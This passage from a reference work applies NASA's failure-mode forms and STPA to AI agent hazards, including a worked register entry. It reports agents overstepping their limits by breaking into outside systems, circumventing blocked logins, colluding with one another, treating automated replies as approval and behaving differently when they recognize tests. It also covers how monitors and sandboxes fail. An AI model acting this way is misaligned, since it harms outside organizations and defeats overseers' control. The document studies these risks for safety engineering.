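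The last row of the table closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion, and the row on group behavior covers the apparent collusion, which OpenAI's categories did not. But Pan and colleagues wrote after that summer's incidents and cite them. The match shows that a list can incorporate lessons from past incidents, as NASA's failure-history field was supposed to do, but it is poor evidence that the method would have predicted the intrusion.

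The table has no columns for effect or criticality, which were the basis of NASA's list. Without them, a board cannot tell which failure modes require a waiver or deserve its attention first. Elsewhere in their paper, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity if one occurs. They warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few may be catastrophic.

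Estimating the probability of failure requires a record of use as well as of failures. In one case study, Pan and colleagues analyze 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. The companies also reported their mileage, so an analyst can calculate the rate per mile and see whether it falls. Reports of AI agent incidents rarely include an equivalent, such as the number of tasks or tool calls, so even a complete list of incidents may not be enough to estimate how often they will occur.

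### Starting from control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. It has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the outcomes that people will not accept and the states of the system that could lead to them. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, the hazard "the agent sends secret data outside the company" becomes "the agent must not send secret data outside the company."
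2. **Map the control structure.** A diagram shows who or what gives instructions, what they control, and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks whether each instruction could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if someone gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
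4. **Explain how they could happen.** For each unsafe action, the analyst looks for causes in equipment, software, people and organizations, including mistaken beliefs about the state of the system.

An order to shut down an AI agent illustrates the third step. Even if no part is broken, the staff might not give the order when the agent is stealing data, or might give it too late. They might also shut down an agent that has done nothing wrong, or leave it off long after they have fixed the problem, which would lose the company useful work.

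In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario in which a company does internal research with an AI agent it does not fully trust. He identified six possible losses and 18 hazards, then followed one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps and worked out the causes of four unsafe control actions.

One cause was business pressure, which could delay a shutdown, especially if the security staff lacked the authority to overrule the research leadership. Another was the design's reliance on a human reviewer's judgment, which the agent might influence. A third was a software bug that could prevent a safeguard from working, and nobody would notice if the system never checked the result. An ordinary FMEA might have found the bug but would probably have missed the conflict over authority.

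The evidence for STPA is still limited. Mylius compared his results with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario that was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding additional causes was a fairly easy test. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found them too. He also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is better evidence that STPA is practical, though it concerned reliability and not the behavior of an AI model.

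### Functions and specifications

One objection to these methods is that a trained model has no parts list. As Touzet and colleagues explain, an automated procedure fits the model's internal values to data, and nobody chooses what each value does. An engineer who opened a landing gear could find the gland nut that had failed in a test, but no one can reliably locate the part of a model that determines whether it obeys an instruction.

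An analyst can divide an AI system by function, as NASA's analysts divided hardware into functional units. An AI agent's functions might include retrieving a document, choosing a tool and requesting approval for an action. This works well when separate software performs a function, such as blocking unapproved payments, but less well when one model both chooses the tool and judges whether the action needs approval. A single change in training could affect both functions, so listing them on separate rows of a risk register would make their failures look more independent than they are.

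Identifying a failure mode also requires a specification. Closing during firing counted as a failure of the booster valve because the design required the valve to stay open, but no design document covers everything a general-purpose model might do. Pan and colleagues propose instead writing a specification for each job that lists the permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping, and actions that need a person's confirmation. Developers would then enforce these rules with permissions that the agent cannot change.

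With such a specification, an agent that deletes a file outside its assigned folder has failed as clearly as a valve that closes at the wrong time. A rule about who may authorize an action would also cover the agent in the July intrusion that treated another agent's "GO" as permission. Specifications therefore answer the objection for unauthorized actions, because an engineer can compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do.

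They are much less helpful for honesty and judgment. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it through invalid reasoning. But they warn that a model's written reasoning may be a justification composed after the fact. An inspector could find a flaw in the written reasoning without knowing whether it affected the answer.

### Outcomes and uses

NASA's analysts could name the worst effect of a failure because they knew what the shuttle was for. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't tell whether an error will end up in a school essay or a hospital record. If an analyst assumes the most dangerous use, nearly every failure mode becomes Criticality 1. NASA had already rated all its software that way, so the rating didn't separate serious errors from minor ones.

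The effects of an error are much easier to trace when a risk register entry is written for one particular use. A company that runs an agent on its own code knows which data and tools the agent can reach, so it can trace what an error would affect. A company that sells access to a model knows less about its customers' systems, and one that publishes a model for anyone to download is unlikely to be able to trace the effects this way.

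For those wider releases, analysts can start from an outcome, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and work back to what would make it possible. The capability thresholds that AI developers use partly follow this approach. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who the attacker is, what they target and which steps they take.

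Starting from outcomes also helps identify harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong. Each component seems to work when tested alone. An FMEA could easily miss the problem, but an analyst who started with "the technician follows an outdated procedure" would soon ask who removes old documents from the database.

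However, the shuttle program shows a danger of broad outcome entries. Engineers discovered that a software error could make the solid rocket boosters separate too early. The contractor and a NASA manager signed off on the problem because they decided that an accepted hazard on the list already covered this outcome. According to the National Research Council, they never told the people responsible for auditing the list that software could also cause it. An entry for an outcome needs a separate line for each known cause, or people can treat a new cause as already accepted.

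STPA has a related weakness because its diagram depends on what the analyst knows. The agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated through a server that OpenAI had provided for software packages. A diagram drawn before the test would probably have connected each agent to the server but not to the other agents. The analyst could still have listed "an agent reaches the internet" as a hazard and checked every connection that might allow it. An entry that names an outcome can therefore cover an unexpected method, as long as someone has thought of the outcome.

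### The equipment around the model

Much of an AI system is ordinary engineering, such as permissions, network connections, logs and monitoring programs. Each of these has a defined function, so an analyst can list how it might fail even without understanding the model.

A staff-only setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms turned off both the biological weapons filter and its logging. That failure and the configuration error that let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September 2026 would both fit on a NASA form.

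The National Research Council's 1993 objection to software FMEA concerned mistakes in a program's logic or design, so it applies only partly to such equipment. A filter that is switched off or a log that receives no records is a simpler case, because the function is missing and an automatic check can detect that. A filter that runs but misclassifies a request is harder to itemize, especially if the filter is a trained model.

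This approach is also the best available response to a model that behaves differently when tested. Touzet and colleagues warn that laboratory results are unlikely to show with certainty how a model will behave elsewhere. The problem is worse if the model recognizes the test. The landing gear strut could not change its behavior because it was being tested, so its manufacturer could use the test results as evidence for flight. The test section of a model's retention rationale, however, might contain excellent results that do not apply to ordinary use.

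Dividing the model's work into functions doesn't help, because evidence about each function still comes from tests. Starting from outcomes identifies possible harms but not how likely they are. But engineers can test the equipment around the model, assuming that the model will try to defeat it. If an agent has no working connection to the payment system, it cannot send money even if it tries to. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, similarly recommend treating increasingly capable language models as potential adversaries when designing the systems around them.

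This approach bases the safety argument on the strength of the barriers around the model rather than on the model's behavior. It works best for agents with narrow permissions. A model that advises people can still cause harm if they believe a wrong answer, and network rules can't prevent that. For deceptive alignment, a register can therefore list the barriers and the results of testing them, but it can't yet give a reliable likelihood for the hazard.

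### Changing models and missing entries

Any entry can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because earlier evidence may no longer hold. If a system learns from experience, they would treat each change it retains as a repair that needs a new round of testing.

NASA had a similar rule after Challenger, but many of its waivers still went ten years without review. AI developers change their products far more often than NASA changed the Shuttle. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within about ten weeks in 2026. If developers had to rewrite thousands of entries by hand for every release, their registers would soon be as neglected as NASA's.

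Dividing the entries by what they depend on would reduce the work. An entry about a network permission can remain valid when the model changes, provided a more capable model hasn't found a way around the barrier. An entry that relies on the model refusing to do something needs new evidence for each release. Mylius adds that the control diagram used in STPA helps staff see which instructions a change affects, and that language models could do some of the analysis. He cites research that describes AI-written safety arguments as still experimental, so a developer would still need people to check the results.

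Even an up-to-date register would be incomplete. Gutfraind and Bier explain why this matters with the standard formula for total risk:

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how often event *i* is expected to occur each year, and *c*ᵢ is the harm it does each time. The sum leaves out any event that nobody has listed, so the total is too low by an unknown amount. They consider it impractical to list every event for systems built on language models, particularly when an adversary can adapt.

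A defender of itemizing can reply that the shuttle list was also incomplete. According to the National Research Council, previously identified hazards had caused nearly every catastrophic accident since the missile and space programs began. Given that record, NASA needed to control the dangers it knew about more than to lengthen its list.

The reply is persuasive for familiar hazards such as excessive permissions and disabled filters. OpenAI had warned in its framework that a capable model might bypass its sandbox, and weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet. Acting on those warnings might have helped more than a fuller list.

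The comparison is weaker for new abilities and deliberate attacks. By 1988 engineers had decades of experience with rockets, while the most capable AI agents have been in use for only a short time. Unlike a rocket, an attacker also searches for failure modes the designers missed, and some AI agents have already done something similar when a task gave them a reason to.

For these hazards, Gutfraind and Bier recommend protections that do not depend on predicting the exact event, such as safety margins, several layers of defense and a safe state the system returns to after anything unusual. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields. When researchers reviewed the catalogue for one system that was producing false answers, they judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. Gutfraind and Bier do not report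 how much these strategies reduced the errors. The catalogue includes FMECA, so a developer who adopted it would still list failure modes but would also have general protections against any the lists missed.

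## An AI agent hazard written out on NASA's form

An example entry makes it easier to judge whether AI hazards can be itemized. No AI developer appears to have published one in NASA's format, so the entry in this section was written for this reference. Its hazard is an AI agent that acts on outside systems beyond its authorized scope, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

The entry covers only agents about as capable as GPT-6 Astra that a developer runs on its own software and security work. Deliberate misuse by people would need a separate entry.

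The last column shows whether an outsider could fill in each field from public evidence, only the developer could, or nobody can do so reliably yet.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Item | An AI agent at about the level of GPT-6 Astra, with a command line, login credentials and a network connection | Public evidence |
| Exact tools, credentials and network routes | Left blank | Developer only |
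| Function | Complete assigned tasks on the systems named in the assignment | Public evidence |
| Failure mode | Acts on an outside system that nobody authorized it to touch | Public evidence |
| Causes outside the model | An impossible or nearly impossible task; unclear limits; an open network route; an automated message mistaken for approval | Public evidence |
| Causes inside the model | Unknown | Not fillable |
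| Worst-case effect | Control of another organization's network, with loss of life if a hospital or utility depends on it | Public evidence |
| Time available to react | Left blank | Developer only |
| Criticality | 1R if the safeguards are real backups, otherwise 1 | Public evidence |
| Screen A, for containment and monitoring | Passes if the developer tests them regularly | Developer only |
| Screen A, for training | No reliable answer | Not fillable |
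| Screen B | Fails | Public evidence |
| Screen C | Fails | Public evidence |
| Retention rationale: design, test and operational use | Draft below | Public evidence |
| Retention rationale: inspection records | Left blank | Developer only |
| Failure history | Partial table below | Developer only |
| Approving authority for a particular run | Left blank | Developer only |

### The failure and its worst effect

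An engineer can observe this failure mode directly, because a connection to a system outside the assignment shows up in a network log.

The outside causes come from known incidents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives several reasons. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its scope. AISI had also given the agents internet access without specifically telling them not to use it against outsiders.

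But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the setup does not fully explain the incident. The rest of the cause is presumably in the model, and nobody can yet identify it precisely enough to write it on a form.

The best public evidence about the worst effect comes from a later test, in which AISI told agents to gain administrative control of the research systems on a simulated company network it had built with security specialists. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

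The result makes control of an outside network a credible worst case, but it does not show that an agent could take over a well-defended company. The network had no security staff to respond, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

For anyone to die, the agent would also have to disrupt something that people's lives depend on. NASA's rule was to classify a hazard by its worst outcome, which puts this one in the most serious category. A NASA board might still have disagreed, as one did over the robot arm.

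This field would also have gone out of date quickly. An analyst writing about GPT-5.6 Sol in July could reasonably have chosen a milder effect, but GPT-6 Astra came out in September. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI had planned to use the simulated network for several months, but models beat it as soon as AISI tested them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

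### The 2026 failure history

An agent's failure history has to include other companies' models. Each model is on the market for only a few months, so its own record is short, and several developers have had similar failures.

The public record is uneven. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarizes several incidents that the companies or governments involved have confirmed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it flagged as critical until months after they occurred. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* cover further OpenAI disclosures.

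The evidence about Google's models is weaker. It comes from an article on a small news site, *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026), and a Russian summary of another outlet's report, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (AndreyEx, 2026).

| Model's developer | What happened | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test in July | Help Net Security |
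| Anthropic | Claude models got into three organizations' systems (Anthropic later found a fourth case) | Cybersecurity tests; a configuration error had left a test environment connected to the internet | Help Net Security |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations; the most serious attempts failed | AISI test in July, with internet access on and the developers' filters off | AISI |
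| OpenAI | An agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files | Australia's prime minister confirmed it in September | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI | Agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI disclosed it in September | Global News |
| Google | A Gemini model got into real company systems | It had broken out of a test environment | Cross |
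| OpenAI | Four more incidents involved financial, medical and government data | OpenAI disclosed them in October | Forlini |
| Google, according to the experimenters | About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records | A research firm gave them an impossible task in October and told them never to stop | AndreyEx |
| OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them | OpenAI disclosed it in November | Hindustan Times |

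Many of these incidents happened in tests. That could mean tests are unusually dangerous, since developers often run them with some safeguards removed. It could also mean that testers watch their agents more closely than other users do.

The table is almost certainly incomplete. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company had made public only 27 of at least 80 losses of control, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If the allegation is correct, about two-thirds of those incidents are missing from the public record.

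### Rates from AISI's tests

AISI is the best public source of rates because it reports how many times it ran its tests and how many times something went wrong. The July incident came from 122 runs with seven models. In September, AISI published results from a simulation that gave models a chance to carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others will use.

| Test | Model | Result |
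|---|---|---|
| Live internet, July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 17 unauthorized actions, in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 unauthorized actions, in 1 of 35 runs (2.9 percent) |
| | Five other models | None in 44 runs |
| | All seven models | 19 unauthorized actions, in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent) |
| Simulated supply-chain attack, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs |
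| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed an attack in 6.3 percent of runs |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |

None of these figures estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters in both tests to measure the models' full abilities. The models that misbehaved in July are not commercially available in that configuration. In the simulation, AISI also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's Italian news article *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

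The July runs were not independent either, so the 10 runs do not count as 10 separate failures. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the 19 actions.

The models may also have recognized that they were in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September results. When Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions at "concerning rates", but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Such a model might behave better in the real world, but it might also mistake a real system for a simulated one and attack it. AISI could not determine when its July agent understood that it was affecting real people.

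GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely with the test. It acted against outsiders in 2.9 percent of AISI's live runs and completed a supply-chain attack in 6.3 percent of the simulated ones. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that it took forbidden or out-of-scope actions 12.6 percent of the time in a different set of AISI cybersecurity tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a rate of 55.4 percent in OpenAI's own test, which had shortcuts planted around very hard tasks.

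The tests even give conflicting results about which model is safer. Astra never attacked the shortcuts OpenAI planted, so it looked much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Part of the difference may be that Astra is more capable and so completes more of the attacks it begins, but that would not reduce the harm to a company whose software it had compromised.

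### Whether the safeguards count as backups

OpenAI uses three main layers of protection against this failure: training the model to respect limits, monitoring what it does, and containing it in an isolated environment. OpenAI calls the model's alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. The hazard is a 1R if monitoring and containment would stop the harm after training had failed, and a 1 if they would not.

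This choice affected the ratings for the shuttle's robot arm. According to Hinsdale (1988), *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Assessment Final Report*, the arm's maker counted its malfunction-detection software as a backup. NASA therefore rated uncommanded motion 2 for hardware and 1R for function, instead of the 1 for both that McDonnell Douglas had proposed.

A monitor for an AI agent counts as a backup only if it acts in time. In AISI's incident, the unauthorized activity began on July 25, but the alert that exposed it did not come until July 28. AISI then ended every run within an hour. The malicious code failed to get into the open-source project because a human reviewer there, who was not one of AISI's safeguards, rejected it.

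**Screen A** covers whether anyone can check the backups between missions. A developer can check containment by trying to reach outside addresses from inside the environment, and a monitor by feeding it records of past incidents. Training is harder to check, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently afterward.

**Screen B** covers whether the loss of a backup is easy to notice. Containment might pass, since escaped traffic can trigger an alarm. Monitoring fails because Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, as OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text. Still, if a monitor raises no alerts, staff cannot easily tell whether the agent behaved well or the monitor missed something.

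McDonnell Douglas made Screen B easier to pass by assuming that any signal connected to the orbiter's monitoring or warning system was good enough, without checking whether the crew watched it. The same assumption would be risky for AI agents. The California lawsuit alleges that an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged a search for vulnerabilities on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the company assumed the activity was part of the test.

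**Screen C** tests whether one credible cause could defeat every backup. The hazard fails this screen because there are at least two candidates. One is a decision to test a model under permissive conditions, which can remove filters, open the network and leave monitoring inadequate all at once. Another is an increase in the model's abilities. AISI warns that both sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

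### Why shared causes matter

A simple calculation shows how much a shared cause can weaken two good safeguards. The figures are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer has two safeguards, and each misses 1 dangerous case in 20. Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, the first safeguard misses 500. If the misses are independent, the second misses 1 in 20 of those 500, so 25 cases, or 1 in 400, get past both.

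Now suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause. Both safeguards miss the same 100 cases for that reason. Each also misses 400 others, and about 16 of those coincide by chance. Together they miss 116 cases, or about 1 in 86. In general, if *p* is the miss rate of each safeguard and *s* is the fraction of misses with a shared cause, the chance that both fail is approximately:

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

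With *p* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.2, this gives 0.01 + 0.0016 = 0.0116. The shared cause accounts for most of the total, even though it produces only a fifth of each safeguard's misses.

Adding a third, equally good safeguard would reduce joint failures to 1 in 8,000 if all three were independent. If the shared cause defeated the third one as well, the rate would only fall from 1 in 86 to about 1 in 99. Halving the frequency of the shared cause, with each safeguard's overall miss rate unchanged, would help more, reducing joint failures to about 1 in 142 with only two safeguards.

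Nobody has published the real overlap between training and monitoring, but OpenAI's system card includes a result that looks like overlap between two other protections. In simulated office and browser tasks, OpenAI gave agents a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorized outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. The same proportional reduction would have lowered Astra's rate to about 1.4 percent.

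Astra's training may have already prevented most of the errors that the policy catches. Chance could also explain part of the difference. Either way, a developer that multiplied the two protections' separate success rates would have overestimated their combined effect.

### A draft retention rationale

Using OpenAI's published evidence, an engineer could write the following case for keeping the agent in use:

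- **Design.** The developer trains the agent to respect limits and runs it in an isolated environment. Monitors read its actions and its written reasoning.
- **Test.** Astra made no attempt to get around a second model that had blocked one of its actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs. Astra also made no attacks on the planted shortcuts.
- **Inspection.** Each model must pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and monitoring covers every session in which it uses tools.
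- **Failure history.** Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Operational use.** The agent asks for confirmation before certain consequential actions, and staff can stop its work when a monitor raises an alert.

Each statement has support in OpenAI's publications, and a busy board might find the whole persuasive. Like the booster joint's rationale, however, it leaves out the evidence on the other side. An honest version would need to add the following:

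- Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessor. It occasionally did so even after AISI had rewritten the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems.
- Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It sometimes treated an automated reply as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.
- When Astra met a barrier such as a denied login, it looked for a way around in 19 percent of runs. This was far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 64 percent, but the cases were mostly low-stakes ones.
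- The test with planted shortcuts covered only two services, on unusually hard tasks. OpenAI itself warns that a rate of zero there does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.
- OpenAI's measurements of communication between agents did not cover agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, although the company had noticed such communication in internal testing.

The 53 percent reduction may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI identified misbehavior in that simulation by judging Astra's written reasoning. Astra may have continued some of the misbehavior without writing it down, which would make the evidence for both the training and the monitoring wrong.

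OpenAI published much of this contrary evidence itself. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for omitting the independent findings about simulated attacks, but notes that the system card described them. OpenAI also expanded the card's discussion of limitations six days after release.

### The signature

Running one agent on one hard task with internet access is a much smaller decision than releasing a model, and only the developer knows who makes that smaller decision. Yet several incidents in the table followed from choices at about this level.

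Such a choice can go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. NASA's old waivers had the same problem. A dated signature would have shown the people running the July test that the judgment concerned weaker models, though it would not have made the judgment correct.

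AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

### What the form adds to a system card and what it hides

A system card for a model like Astra contains far more evidence than one form could hold, but it scatters the evidence about a single hazard. OpenAI's card reports results on blocked actions, office tasks, communication between agents and hidden reasoning in different sections. The form groups them under one failure, so a reader can see the 0 percent from OpenAI's test next to the 29.2 percent from AISI's.

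The form also lets a reader match causes with measures, as Hoskins and Finnegan did for the booster valve. The draft rationale has measures for unclear limits and open network routes, but none to ensure that a task is solvable or to stop an automated message from passing as approval. The first gap has a known remedy, since AISI has started checking that its tasks are solvable by the intended route.

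Rating failures by their worst case exaggerates ordinary ones, as it did for the shuttle. The overreach that OpenAI found in its coding simulation mostly involved actions such as using privileged access without clear approval. Those actions would fall in the same category as taking over a hospital's network. A likelihood column would not yet separate them, because the available rates depend too much on test conditions.

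Treating "an agent" as the item also hides how the number of agents affects the hazard, which mattered at Hugging Face. An analyst could list the group as a separate item, but would then have to assume a group size.

NASA's failure analysis excluded human error, so an analyst who followed its rules would have to leave out the configuration error that connected Anthropic's test to the internet and the faulty instructions in AISI's test. The entry in this section includes such causes, so it is partly a hazard analysis written on a failure-mode form.
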